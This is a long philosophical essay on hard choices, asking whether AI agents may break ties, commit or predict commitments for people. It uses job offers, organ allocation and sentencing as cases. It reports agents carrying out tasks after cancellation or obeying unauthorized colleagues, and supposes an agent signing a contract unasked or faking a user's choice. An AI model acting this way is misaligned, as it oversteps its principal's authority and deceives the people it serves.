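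Another objection is that people can't get rid of responsibility by delegating a choice to a machine. Ezio Di Nucci argues that managers who let a machine allocate a hospital's resources are as responsible for the result as if they had done it themselves. Danaher agrees that they are responsible for delegating, but thinks delegating can be blameless even when making the decision themselves could not have been. Two farmers who dispute the ownership of a field can sensibly go to an arbitrator, and doing so doesn't make the verdict their own decision. Danaher also thinks it is often unfair to blame anyone for the outcome of a tragic choice.

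Danaher admits that companies could abuse this argument by calling a choice tragic to avoid blame. He therefore wants people to discuss openly whether a choice really is tragic before they give it to a machine. He also warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions. His argument supports letting Mara delegate a choice she can't bear to make, but not letting an agent take the choice from her without asking.

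### Does choosing make people feel worse?

People often want to be relieved of a choice. According to *Toss and Turn or Toss and Stop?*, a paper on coin flips, they more often prefer to delegate when the options are very similar or undesirable, when they might regret the decision or take the blame for it, and when they are choosing for others.

In *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) analysed 19 interviews about babies who had died after a decision to limit life support. Parents had made the decision in the nine American cases, and doctors had made it in the ten French cases. The American parents often spoke of guilt, and one felt that she had "played a part in an execution". None of the French parents mentioned guilt. But the hospitals also differed in how much they told parents and how well they supported them, so the interviews alone can't show that choosing caused the difference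 in guilt.

The researchers then gave a similar story to 177 students at Cornell University. Some had to decide, while others read that the doctors had decided. The researchers compared the students who withdrew treatment with those who read that the doctors had withdrawn it. On a scale from 1 to 9, the choosers rated their negative feelings at 7.35 on average, compared with 6.61 for students who read that the doctors had explained both options and then decided. Yet the choosers were more confident that the decision was the best one, and they didn't want to give up the choice. They rated the idea of having the doctors decide instead at only 2.74, while the others rated the idea of deciding themselves at 4.76.

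Students felt as bad as the choosers did when the doctors withdrew treatment without mentioning any alternative. If the same holds for other choices, an agent that silently accepts an offer may not spare its principal much distress. In another study, the choosers felt no worse than the others if the doctors had said that nothing else could be done. An agent couldn't honestly tell Mara that, because in a hard choice there is another option that is no worse.

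These students weren't facing a hard choice in that sense, because Botti and colleagues describe withdrawing treatment as the medically better option. The doctors in their stories also decided for reasons, not by chance. The experiments show that being the one who decides can be painful even when a person is confident that she is right, but they don't show that she would feel better if a machine had chosen at random.

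### Does it matter who makes an arbitrary choice?

Botti and colleagues explain their results by suggesting that people feel better about good outcomes, and worse about bad ones, when they feel they caused them. Mara is choosing between two good jobs, so making the choice herself might leave her happier with the one she gets.

Psychologists have long reported that people like an option more after they have chosen it. But as the Association for Psychological Science's *Current Decisions Shape Your Future Preferences* explains, someone who chooses Paris over Athens and then rates it higher may have liked Paris more all along. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, avoided this problem by having people choose blindly. They asked 21 people to rate 80 holiday destinations by how happy a holiday there would make them. They then said that the names of two destinations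 would flash up too briefly to see, and asked participants to press a button for the one they preferred, but showed only nonsense symbols. Afterwards the screen showed two destinations, usually ones the participant had rated the same, with a star above the one they had supposedly chosen.

When people rated the destinations again, their ratings rose for the ones they had "chosen" and stayed the same for the ones they had "rejected". In two further experiments, with 19 and 20 people, a computer openly made the selections at random, and the ratings did not change.

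If this carries over to jobs, Mara may not come to like A as much if her agent tosses the coin as she would if she picked A herself. That would be a reason to leave even an arbitrary selection to her, but a small one, because the ratings rose by only a fraction of a point on a six-point scale and nobody went on any of these holidays. The participants also thought they were expressing a preference, unlike someone who knowingly tosses a coin. Sharot and colleagues suspect that people also become more committed to an option after tossing a coin over a major decision, but they didn't test this.

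"Committed" has a weaker meaning here than it has for Chang. The researchers suggest that people may feel uneasy about having favoured one of two options they liked equally, and reduce the unease by liking the chosen one more, or that they may take their choice as evidence of what they prefer. Neither explanation involves putting oneself behind an option, as commitment does for Chang. Egan and colleagues found a similar effect in young children and capuchin monkeys, which makes it even less likely that the effect depends on commitment in Chang's sense.

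The effect also seems to depend on what people believe about who chose. An agent could therefore accept A for Mara, then let her think she had chosen it by pressing a button that did nothing. She might like A more, but she would still not have decided where to work. So what she gains by really deciding must be more than a stronger liking for A.

### Letting a coin influence a real decision

For *Heads or Tails*, the economist Steven Levitt (2016) set up a website where people struggling with a decision in their own lives, such as whether to quit a job, end a relationship or go on a diet, could toss a virtual coin. One side stood for making a change and the other for carrying on as before. He collected 22,511 usable tosses in about a year, and surveyed people two months and six months later.

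After two months, people whose coin landed on making a change were about 25 percentage points more likely to say they had made one. The effect was about a third as large for important decisions as for less important ones. People who made an important change also reported being about one point out of ten happier, but this doesn't show that the change made them happier, because they may have differed from the others to begin with.

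To estimate the effect of the change itself, Levitt compared everyone whose coin came up for a change with everyone whose coin did not, whatever they went on to do. Because the coin sorted people at random, the two groups should have been alike beforehand. He then divided the difference in their average happiness by the difference in the share who made the change. For example, if 20 more people in every hundred made a change in the first group than in the second, and the first group was 0.1 points happier on average, the estimated effect of changing would be 0.5 points for the people whom the coin swayed. This assumes that the coin affected happiness only through what people did.

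Levitt estimated that making an important change raised people's happiness six months later by about one standard deviation, a large effect. At two months the effect of important changes was not statistically significant, and minor changes had no measurable effect at either point. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt 2021), the published version, adds that people whose coin came up for an important change were also more satisfied with their decisions. Many participants followed Levitt's popular work, and only 8,159 completed surveys came back after six months, so the results may not hold for everyone.

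Levitt didn't test whether a coin does as well as a commitment. Everyone in his study tossed a coin, and some of them may have committed to the result. He also left choices such as "college A or college B" out of his analysis of happiness, because the colleges differed from person to person. Mara's choice between two new jobs is much more like these than like a choice between quitting and staying.

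If anything, his results suggest that many of his participants faced a different problem from Mara's. People whose options really are evenly balanced should end up about equally happy, on average, whichever they choose. Those who made a change were happier, so many of them may have been wrong to think their options were so evenly balanced. This fits Regan's view that apparent incomparability is ignorance, although an option can make someone happier without being better for her in every way she cares about.

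In *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), a press release about the research, Levitt recommends choosing change whenever one can't decide. An agent that adopted this rule would use a fixed tie-break instead of a random one, and it would push all its users toward change. The rule has some evidence behind it, unlike a weight of 0.5, but it wouldn't help Mara, since both of her offers are a change.

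Levitt's participants were also free to ignore the coin. On important decisions, only 56 per cent had done what it indicated after two months, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. An agent that tosses a coin and signs a contract takes away this freedom. Jaffé, Douneva and Greifeneder (2020), in *Solve the dilemma by spinning a penny?*, call a coin a "decider" when people directly follow its suggestion, but it can be used in other ways. Uni Nova's *How tossing coins can help* describes experiments at the University of Basel in which people chose a five-course meal from a menu of appealing dishes. They tossed a coin before each decision but treated the result as an aid rather than an instruction. Mara's agent could also use a coin this way, by showing her that it came up for A and waiting for her answer before accepting anything.

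## Could an AI make the commitment itself, or predict the person's?

Mara's agent might not need to wait for her answer if it could commit to one of the jobs itself, or if it knew which one she would commit to. One objection to the agent committing is that no AI can commit to anything. Another is that an AI could commit, but not on Mara's behalf. A third is that it could commit for her, but people shouldn't let it. These objections are easy to confuse, but better technology might one day remove the first without removing the other two.

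### Ties in neural networks

Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, argue that agents can break ties by willing a reason, in Chang's sense, and that current AI systems can't. They look mainly at ensembles, which are groups of neural networks that learn the same task in different ways. Each network's answer counts as a vote. If a photo gets five votes for "dog" and five for "cat", the software can break the tie in one of four ways:

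- **Logic:** it answers "dog" if its training data contained more dogs than cats.
- **Mathematics:** it compares how confident the networks were, or finds the known image most like this one.
- **An arbitrary rule:** it follows whichever of the tied networks has the lowest number.
- **Chance:** it draws random numbers.

Swanepoel and Corks then imagine a hiring program choosing between two equally suitable candidates. A human manager could make one candidate's membership of a debating club her reason for hiring that person. Other people might find this arbitrary, but it would be her reason, and she would stand by it. Swanepoel and Corks find nothing like this in the four methods.

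A programmer could add a rule that favours debaters to break ties, and the program would then hire the same person as the manager. So the survey of methods doesn't explain what the manager has that the software lacks. To explain this, Swanepoel and Corks turn to the philosopher David Velleman, who holds that agents try to make sense of themselves and what they do. A program with no sense of itself can't do this. Their conclusion therefore depends more on a view about selves than on how networks break ties.

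The photo is also a poor model for Mara's choice because it shows either a dog or a cat, and the tie comes from not knowing which. Some early classifiers returned an error when votes were tied, but critics objected, and tie-breaking became a standard part of the design. That makes sense for sorting photos, but an agent with the same design would break Mara's tie without telling her there was one.

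### Normative powers

Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, think robots lack "normative powers", the ability to create reasons or duties by an act such as promising. Having such a power depends partly on who one is, which is why a visitor can't run a meeting by saying the same words as the chairperson. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that robots have no will to exercise and no personal autonomy that others should respect, so a robot may do one thing rather than another without creating any reason.

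They don't think a robot's designer could fill this gap by committing in advance. If the designer makes the robot favour craft, the robot will treat Mara's choice as an easy one. They compare the designer to someone who builds a faulty voting machine and so has power over the election, but hasn't exercised anyone's right to vote.

It seems more promising for Mara to commit in advance and tell her agent. Laitinen and Sahlgren object that this can lead to new hard choices. Suppose she commits to her craft, which narrows the permissible weight on craft to between 0.6 and 0.7, and another offer arrives that scores 6 for craft and 7.5 for closeness. At a weight of 0.6 it beats A by 6.6 to 6.4, but at 0.7 it loses by 6.45 to 6.8, so the agent would have to call her. That is inconvenient, but it hardly shows that her instruction was useless, since it did settle the choice between A and B.

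### Goodman's hard limit

Goodman (2021) makes a more mathematical argument in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*. Machine learning requires an objective function, which rates a system's performance with a single number. Like a utility function, it therefore can't represent two options that are on a par. Goodman concludes that there is a "hard limit" on what AI can decide. He also doubts the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that a machine could learn what someone values just by watching her choices. If Chang is right, part of what Mara values depends on reasons she hasn't created yet.

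But training a system with a single number doesn't mean it will rank everything on a single scale. Biologists can describe natural selection as favouring whatever leaves the most descendants, yet it produced people who find careers hard to compare. Language models don't seem to use a single scale either. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), researchers repeatedly asked seven models to compare pairs of jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives. No single ranking, however noisy, could explain the inconsistencies in the models' answers, and a combination of several rankings predicted the answers better.

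This resembles Hájek and Rabinowicz's set of permissible rankings, although nobody has shown that a reasonable person could hold each of the rankings in a language model. Wang suggests building such a set deliberately. The agent would treat a choice as hard if its sets of weights ranked the options differently, so it wouldn't be limited to a single number for each option. That leaves only Goodman's claim that a machine can't commit once it has recognised a hard choice, which the mathematics doesn't establish.

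### What language-model agents add

The hiring program and the robot may seem out of date now that AI agents can discuss Sartre's student at length. Wang criticises Chang and Goodman for ignoring this ability and points out that an advanced language model can describe a choice as hard and explain which option is better in which respect.

Recognising a hard choice without a hint is more difficult. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave models a person's ranking of individual items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. When the ranking didn't settle the matter, the two models in one follow-up test almost never said so, whether the ranking was written in symbols or in ordinary language. They correctly answered every matching question that the ranking did settle. They were much better at detecting when an item was missing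 from the ranking. An agent like this might tell Mara that it lacked information about a job, but not that the choice was still open given the information she had provided.

It is also unclear how well these agents keep commitments. Computer scientists have long used "commitment" for an agent's persistence in its own intentions, and later for what one agent owes another, as *Empty Commitments* (2026) recounts. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the second kind in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* In a simulated team chat, an agent promised one person that it would do something later, such as book a room once an agenda was final. Someone then cancelled the request. Only the person it had promised, or someone authorised by that person or by the operator's policy, could release the agent from the promise.

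A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, carried out the promised task in 69 per cent of runs after that person cancelled it herself. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then acted anyway a few turns later. The larger gpt-6.1-sol never carried out a cancelled task, but without an explicit policy it dropped the promise in 83 per cent of runs when a colleague with no authority told it to. When the agents kept a written ledger of their promises, four of the five models tested stopped acting on cancelled ones.

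Engineers can make an agent more persistent by giving it better records, but Chang's kind of commitment also requires someone to stand behind what those records contain. Lehr and colleagues claimed to have found something like a self in GPT-4o, using a classic psychological experiment whose results depend on whether a person has chosen freely. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reply that any effect in a language model is a function of the text in its context window, roughly its working memory. This can't be a complete answer, because people's commitments presumably have a mechanical explanation too. But a model that has learned from human writing could reproduce how people behave after choosing without having a self, so the experiment is weak evidence that it has one.

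Some philosophers think the problem is permanent. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that systems built by optimisation can follow rules but can't respond to norms. By contrast, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that even an AI without feelings could in principle have a conception of the good, John Rawls's term for a person's view of what is worth pursuing. They don't think today's agents have one, or that future models will develop one unless designers aim for it. The system would also have to last, because people pursue a conception of the good over a whole life, and an instance of a language model that runs for a few minutes has little time to pursue one.

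Their view seems more plausible than the claim that AI systems can never commit because of how engineers train them. If their view is right, current agents probably can't commit in Chang's sense, but future agents might, so this gives Mara no lasting reason to keep the decision.

### The Resolution Problem

Wang asks what it would take for an AI to resolve a hard choice instead of just ending it. An agent resolves a choice when it goes from having no preference to having one by deliberating, without learning anything new about the options. A random number gives the agent an outcome but no preference, and fixing a weight gives it a ranking that it didn't reach by deliberating. Sartre's student would resolve his choice if he thought about what mattered to him, came to prefer joining the Free French, and changed as a person in the process.

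Making the commitment requires an agent to change its own objectives, and Wang thinks no known technology lets an AI do this the way people do. Some systems can modify their own reward functions to a limited extent, but people design the procedure for these changes, and the changes serve the designers' purposes. Upbringing and circumstances also influence how people reorder their priorities, but people don't usually do it under the authority of some higher being.

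That difference is real, but it may not be the one that matters. Suppose Mara's parents had raised her to rethink her priorities in whatever way suited the family business. She could still come to prefer A by thinking about it. We might doubt that the preference was fully her own, but she would still have formed it.

Wang also doubts that language models make choices. In his view, a model that recommends Lisbon only plays the part of a decision-maker, because it has no goal of its own to enjoy the seafood there. This is more plausible for a model that gives advice than for one that signs a contract. Suppose Mara's agent reasons for an hour about her offers, writes in its memory that craft comes first, and follows that note afterward. It accepts A, and on Tuesday it turns down the worse version of B. From the outside, the agent seems to have resolved the choice.

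Another run of the same model might have written that family comes first and given equally fluent reasons. The note could therefore be a random choice with reasons added to explain it. Chang's critics suspect the same of people, so this doesn't settle whether the agent has resolved anything, but it does mean that treating the agent's account of its own reasoning as proof that it has is risky.

### Whose commitment would it be?

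Even if an AI agent could commit itself to Mara's craft, that wouldn't commit Mara to it. On Chang's account, a commitment gives a reason to the person who makes it. If Mara's sister commits to Mara's becoming a great violin maker, the sister may have a new reason to lend her money for tools, but Mara has no new reason to use them. Similarly, the agent might gain a reason to accept A, but Mara would start work on Monday with the same reasons as before. Resolving the choice in Wang's sense would also change the agent rather than Mara.

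People can exercise other normative powers through a representative. Mara can authorise someone to sign a contract that binds her. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, the person who received a promise could name a colleague to release the agent from it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) treats this kind of standing as something people confer within their shared practices, rather than a capacity a system has or lacks, and concludes that AI systems don't have it. Even if people did confer it on them, this would help more with contracts than with commitment, because nobody else's recognition can put Mara behind a job.

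*Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without depending on will-based reasons. It starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, that truths form a connected web. If so, a model can fill gaps in its training data by inference, such as working out that Prague is east of Paris from the fact that Paris is west of Prague. Truths about values may not fit together like this. It can be true both that Mara should take A in view of her craft and that she should take B in view of her family. A model that knows a great deal about what she values may therefore not be able to deduce what she should do.

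Queloz adds that "What should I do?" can mean two things. Mara may be asking what the relevant considerations recommend, and she could get that answer from a model that has learned her values. But she may also be asking what she is going to do, given what they recommend. Only she can answer this, because she has to decide whether to act on the recommendation. Even if she made it a rule to obey the model, she would still have to decide when and how to carry out its advice.

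This argument works well against an AI that gives advice, but Mara's agent can sign the contract while she is asleep, without her acting on a recommendation or deciding when to carry it out. She never got to ask her question, so the agent hasn't answered it for her, but she still has a job. Queloz's argument shows that the decision isn't hers, but whether it needs to be hers is a separate question.

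### Should people let an AI resolve hard choices?

Wang gives three reasons against building an AI that could resolve hard choices. An AI that changes its own objectives might end up with dangerous ones. Limiting how far it can change them would help, but the right limit may be difficult to set. People may also want to reserve some decisions about values for themselves, even if a machine could make them. It would also be harder to explain what an AI was doing if its objectives kept changing.

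On the other side, an AI that could resolve hard choices would be useful in any cases where asking a person is impractical and choosing at random is inappropriate. It might also earn more trust, since people may hesitate to rely on a system that never finds anything hard. Wang adds that randomising breaks the link between an agent's internal states and what it does, so if anyone ever wants to hold an AI accountable for its hard choices, the AI will have to resolve them. Wang calls this a big "if" and doesn't decide between the two sides.

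For Mara, the case for such an agent looks weak. She has time to answer, and a change in the agent's priorities has no advantage for her over a coin toss. It also creates a new risk, because an agent that had come to favour craft while choosing her job might begin to turn down invitations from her family.

Goodman goes further and says that delegating choices to AI is "not only impossible, it is unconscionable" when they require people to commit to a particular understanding of what matters. His main example is a hiring algorithm that is supposed to be fair to men and women. One definition of fairness requires the algorithm's estimates to be equally well calibrated for both sexes, and another requires the men and women it recommends to have the same average score. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that such conditions generally conflict. Goodman infers that the definitions are on a par and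 that people must commit to one. This doesn't follow from the conflict alone, because one definition could still be better than the other.

Goodman shows how bad drifting can be by citing the murderer in Albert Camus's *The Stranger* and Hannah Arendt's remarks on people who went along with the Nazis without conviction. Those cases are terrible because of what the people drifted into. Mara's jobs are both permissible, so "unconscionable" seems much too strong a word for knowingly letting the agent select one.

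People also want to draw this line in different places. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey covering 45 scenarios from nine areas of life. In written answers, respondents were often willing to let an AI do much of a task as long as they kept oversight, approval or the final decision. Those who worried about losing personal fulfilment wanted less automation. These findings support letting Mara keep the decision if she wants it, but not requiring her to keep it.

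Another question is whether the agent must be able to tell that her choice is hard. Chang thinks that machines that share people's values and choose for them should face hard choices too, and should stop and wait for a person when they do. Wang objects that she doesn't explain why. People have used decision-making software for decades without expecting it to recognise hard choices, and a self-driving car that stopped for every one would be dangerous. Chang also defines hard choices in terms of reasons, which in Wang's view machines don't respond to. A car, for example, may reliably avoid endangering pedestrians without understanding that there is a reason not to kill them.

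Part of the answer is Wang's own observation that AI agents do a wider range of things than older software, with less supervision. The rest is that Mara's instruction to accept the better job doesn't cover the case where neither is better. An agent that can't detect this case will go beyond what she asked without either of them noticing. An agent can detect it by comparing sets of weights, without responding to reasons or finding anything hard itself. This gives Chang the justification that Wang misses, but only for having agents recognise hard choices, not for having them stop at every one.

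### Forecasting Mara's commitment

An agent that can't commit for Mara may still be able to predict what she would commit to. Medical ethicists have debated a similar proposal for patients who can no longer decide for themselves. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend training a language model on material by or about a patient to predict which treatment the patient would want. An early prototype by another team, which used somewhat different methods, predicted correctly up to 70.6 per cent of the time. Relatives do about as well, misjudging the patient's wishes in around a third of cases.

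Researchers have also built "digital twins", models meant to answer new questions as a particular person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites an accuracy of about 0.72 for twins of 2,058 Americans. This was 88% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers two weeks later, which suggests that people scored about 0.82. But *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that twins with rich personal data scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins that knew only a person's demographics and 0.629 for random answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise found that predictions of personality often stayed close to the population average.

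This matters for hard choices because a prediction based on the average can seem to be based on knowledge of the person. Of the million people with Mara's two offers, 700,000 would commit to their families. An agent that always accepted B would match 70 per cent of the million people's commitments without any information about the individuals. A twin that was right three times in four would match only 50,000 more.

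Better data may improve these forecasts, so suppose Mara's agent is certain that she would commit to her craft if it asked her. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* distinguishes working out what a person would decide from claiming that it is right to act on the answer, two steps that are easy to confuse. The agent could therefore be certain of what Mara would decide without having shown that it is right to act on that prediction.

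On Chang's account, the forecast gives Mara no new reason to take A. She would gain that reason by willing something, and she hasn't done so. Similarly, if a neighbour is certain that Mara would promise to wash his car but hasn't asked her, he can't complain that she hasn't washed it. If he does ask and she promises, she is bound, however sure he was that she would agree.

Funer and Hempeler (2026) make a similar point about patients in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. They quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who hold that an advance directive, a document in which someone settles her future treatment, is "performative, not merely evidentiary". The patient makes a choice by writing it, as well as helping doctors guess what she would choose, whereas even a highly accurate forecast provides only evidence.

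Acting on the forecast also stops it from coming true. If the agent accepts A tonight because Mara would commit to it on Friday, she will have no choice to make on Friday. She may still commit to her craft, but not as a way of deciding between the jobs. So the agent can't claim that it only did early what she was about to do.

It has done better than a coin toss, however. A coin would have come up the same way whatever Mara was like, whereas the agent would have accepted B if she had been someone who would commit to her family. Her character makes a difference to the result even though she does nothing. How much this is worth depends on why her choice matters:

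- If Frankfurt is right that people can't start caring just by deciding to, what Mara cares about may already be settled, and a good forecast could find it before she does. This is the strongest case for letting the agent act.
- Queloz also says that such a choice can feel like a discovery about oneself, but insists that only the person can make it. If her concerns were fully formed beforehand, it is hard to see why nobody else could find out. If they become definite only as she deliberates, the agent would have to predict the whole course of her deliberation.
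- On Bratman's view, Mara needs to adopt a policy. A forecast that she would adopt one won't help her decide how to spend her next free weekend.
- For Raz, she has lost a chance to exercise her will.
- If Regan is right and one job is better, what she would commit to matters only as evidence of which one it is.

### Would her approval afterwards be enough?

Suppose the agent accepts A and tells Mara why, and she says the choice was exactly right. She can still commit to the job, as she could after a coin toss, but her commitment gives her a new reason only from then on. She didn't have that reason when the agent signed.

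Her approval is also poor evidence that the forecast was correct. If either job would change her values so that she favoured it, she would approve of whichever one she got. She would be just as grateful to an agent whose forecast was completely wrong, and that agent might learn from her gratitude that it doesn't need to ask her.

Mara could avoid this by telling the agent beforehand to predict what she would commit to and act on that. The agent would then be acting with her permission, and she could hardly complain that it hadn't consulted her. But she would have authorised a method without committing to either job, much as if she had agreed to a coin toss weighted towards her own character. If she instead told the agent that her craft came first and that it should choose accordingly, she would have made the commitment herself, and the agent would only be carrying it out.

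A forecast can also serve as a draft. Earp and colleagues mention a proposal to let a model of the patient fill in an advance directive while the patient can still approve or edit it. Mara's agent could similarly write that it expects her to take A for the sake of her craft, and leave both offers open until she replies. She might read this and realise that she does stand behind it, or she might approve it because it sounds like her and drift into the job predicted from her data.

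## Does the argument hold when the choice is made for other people?

Mara will have to do the job she commits to, but when a social worker places a child in foster care, the child has to live with the choice. Suppose she can send nine-year-old Leo to an aunt 200 miles away or to a foster family near his school. Living with his aunt would preserve his family ties, living near his school would let him keep his friends, and neither placement is better overall. On Chang's account, if the social worker committed to family ties, she would gain a new reason to choose the aunt and help to determine what kind of social worker she is. But Leo, who would have to move, hasn't committed to anything.

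Much of the appeal of Chang's account is that people shape their own lives by committing. A social worker should not use a decision about Leo to shape her own life, so her commitment would have to matter for some other reason. The same is true of judges and of officials who allocate donated organs. Hiring is a partial exception. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, describes a company that must decide whether it stands for teamwork or individual efficiency. A manager who hires the better team player may be helping the company make that decision, and a company has some claim to decide what kind of company it is.

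### Choosing a rule for livers

In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for who is offered a donated liver first. For a long time, these rules gave priority to patients in the donor's own region. *Fair is fair* (Parent and Caplan, 2017) explains that the sickest patients in regions with plenty of livers got transplants much sooner, and were far less likely to die, than those in regions with few. Sharing livers across longer distances reduces this inequality, but the longer transit costs more and can damage the livers.

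Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, simulated hundreds of possible rules, using records of American patients and donated organs from 2010 and 2011. They ran each simulation 20 times and averaged the results. The rules belonged to seven families. Some divided the country into districts, and others drew circles around the donor's hospital. One of the simplest gave each patient, apart from the most urgent cases, a single score:

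score = severity of disease − λ × distance from the donor's hospital

Here λ is the number of points a patient loses for each nautical mile. The table applies the formula to three invented patients.

| λ | Ana (severity 32, 500 miles away) | Ben (severity 27, 200 miles away) | Carl (severity 22, 20 miles away) | First offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 27 | 22 | Ana |
| 0.01 | 27 | 25 | 21.8 | Ana |
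| 0.02 | 22 | 23 | 21.6 | Ben |
| 0.04 | 12 | 19 | 21.2 | Carl |

For each rule, the researchers recorded the number of deaths, how far the livers travelled, and how much the typical patient's sickness at transplant varied between areas. They plotted these outcomes against one another. Some rules are "dominated", meaning that another rule does better in one respect and no worse in the others. The remaining rules form a frontier, along which a rule with fewer deaths has more inequality between areas or does worse in some other respect. Wang points out that this involves two levels of decision. Once someone has set λ, the formula ranks every patient without further judgement. But the study doesn't determine which rule to adopt, and the researchers left that choice to policymakers.

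AI can improve the options at this second level, but somebody still has to choose one by setting λ. Bertsimas and colleagues also replaced the usual severity score with a machine-learning forecast of which patients would die or become too sick for a transplant within three months. In simulations under the district policy then in force, using the forecast prevented an average of 418 deaths a year. Kasiske, Pyke and Snyder (2020), in *Continuous distribution as an organ allocation framework*, report that combining the forecast with the distance formula gave the lowest mortality of the schemes compared, though they wonder whether doctors and patients would accept a "black box".

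Two rules can be comparable even when neither dominates the other. Wang gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither option dominates, because only one includes cake, but the choice is easy. Similarly, a rule that let 500 more people die each year for a tiny gain in equality would be undominated but clearly worse.

The small-improvement test is more useful. Suppose one rule leads to 1,500 deaths a year and a lot of inequality between areas, while another leads to 1,540 deaths and very little inequality. A policymaker finds neither rule better. If she still finds neither better when the first rule's deaths fall to 1,499, the two were not equally good. Calling saving one life a small improvement is uncomfortable, and someone who thinks preventing deaths always comes before equality will not find this choice hard.

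Some of the difficulty may also come from ignorance. Kasiske and colleagues compare the official simulation model's predictions for a 2013 change in the liver rules with the actual results. For the most urgent group of patients, the model predicted that deaths would rise from 458 to 502 per 100 years spent on the waiting list. The actual rate fell from 542 to 396. They conclude that the model reliably predicts only the direction of a change, but its prediction for this group was wrong even about the direction.

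A frontier also includes only the rules that somebody has thought to simulate. According to the University of Maryland's *New model for U.S. liver transplant allocation could reduce disparities, save lives* (2020), a later design cut the main measure of geographic inequality from 7.26 to 1.61 and could also save about 340 lives over four years. A committee that had already committed to saving lives over equality might have given up some equality unnecessarily.

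### Whose commitment would count?

Kozlovski (2022), in *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design*, applies Chang's account to groups. The main example is a choice between two nuclear reactors, one more secure and the other more sustainable. If they are on a par, a committee could commit to sustainability, for instance by willing that the more sustainable reactor's fit with the group's "green identity" be a reason to build it. Kozlovski suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the people affected by a choice should be the ones who commit. A social media company might have to choose between a newsfeed that shows people diverse opinions and one that shows them opinions they already hold. The company, each user individually, or the public could make the commitment, depending on how far the effects reach.

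Patients who need livers can't each commit for themselves, because Ana can't have her own value of λ without changing Ben's place in the queue. They could vote on a shared value, but each would have a reason to vote for the value that moved them up the list. Ana would want λ to be zero, and Carl would want it to be 0.04. Carl might sincerely believe that communities should keep the organs they donate, but it would be hard for anyone, including Carl, to tell this belief apart from his wish for a liver.

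In practice, several bodies share the decision. The network introduced a system of circles for allocating livers in February 2020, after a federal court declined to block it (HRSA, *Liver policy*). In July 2025 HRSA, the federal health agency that oversees the network, told it to pause work on a continuous score for livers, according to the minutes of an OPTN committee meeting (2025).

Lungs already have such a score. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues describe how they helped design it in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*. The score is a weighted sum of points for urgency, expected survival after a transplant, distance, being hard to match, and being a child or a past living donor. They say people usually agree broadly on what to count and mostly debate the weights. The network's lung committee proposed weights in 2021, the public commented on them, and the board approved them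 that December. Hospitals have used them since March 2023.

In November 2025 the board changed the lung policy by emergency action. OPTN (2026) explains that it was responding to an HRSA directive about inequities in allocation, and that the public could comment afterwards. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) objected that the board had acted without consulting patients and against the unanimous advice of the lung committee.

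It is hard to say whose commitment the new policy expresses. The lung committee opposed it and the patients had no say. The agency may not have committed to anything in Chang's sense either. It cited inequities, and if it was right about them, they would be an ordinary given reason. Kozlovski's rule of thumb favours the way the network set the weights in 2021. But someone could prefer that process just because patients were heard, without believing that anyone created a reason.

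It is also unclear whether a committee can commit. Suppose six members vote to set λ at 0.02 and five vote for 0.01. The six may stand behind their value, but the five do not, and the committee is not a separate person who could. Kozlovski reports that Chang links group commitments to deliberative democracy, and acknowledges that philosophers of parity have not yet addressed the question properly.

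Majority voting can even lead a committee to an option that every member ranks below the one they started with. If three members had each committed to a different ranking from Hájek and Rabinowicz's example of repeated trades, a series of majority votes would take them from option 1 to option 4 in this way.

Bratman's idea of a policy fits a committee better. A committee can adopt a written rule about how much weight to give distance and then reason in line with it, even if some members would have preferred another rule. No member has to commit to the rule personally. A public body also shouldn't drop its rule as readily as Chang allows a person to drop a commitment, because patients rely on the rule when they decide where to register.

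Even if a committee could commit to a weight, a patient might not care whether it had. Suppose the committee sets λ at 0.02, so that Ben gets the liver, and Ana asks why she didn't. The committee could tell her that 0.01 was just as permissible but that it had committed to 0.02. That commitment gives the committee a new reason, but it gives Ana no reason to accept the result, just as a commitment by Mara's sister would give Mara no new reason. Ana can reasonably expect the committee to use a permissible weight and not to set it so as to favour a particular hospital. A committee that picked λ at random from the permissible range would meet both expectations.

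The weaker argument from authority holds up better. If the committee asks an AI to find the best rule, and no rule is best, the committee hasn't yet chosen one. An AI that set λ without asking would be making the committee's decision, just as Mara's agent would be making hers if it accepted A without asking. But the committee has this authority because of its office, not because its members will live with the result. So the argument shows that the AI should go back to the committee, but not that Ana gains anything from the committee's choice.

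### Treating like cases alike

If Mara takes A, and someone with the same offers and the same concerns takes B, neither has anything to complain about. Defendants are in a different position because a judge chooses for them. Suppose that any sentence from two to four years is permissible for a certain burglary. One judge has committed to deterrence and gives four years, while another has committed to rehabilitation and gives two. Two burglars with the same record who committed the same crime then get different sentences depending on which judge was available.

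Each judge can explain her sentence, but neither explanation shows why the first burglar should serve twice as long as the second. For him, the judges' commitments might as well have been a coin toss, because the court's schedule determined which judge he got.

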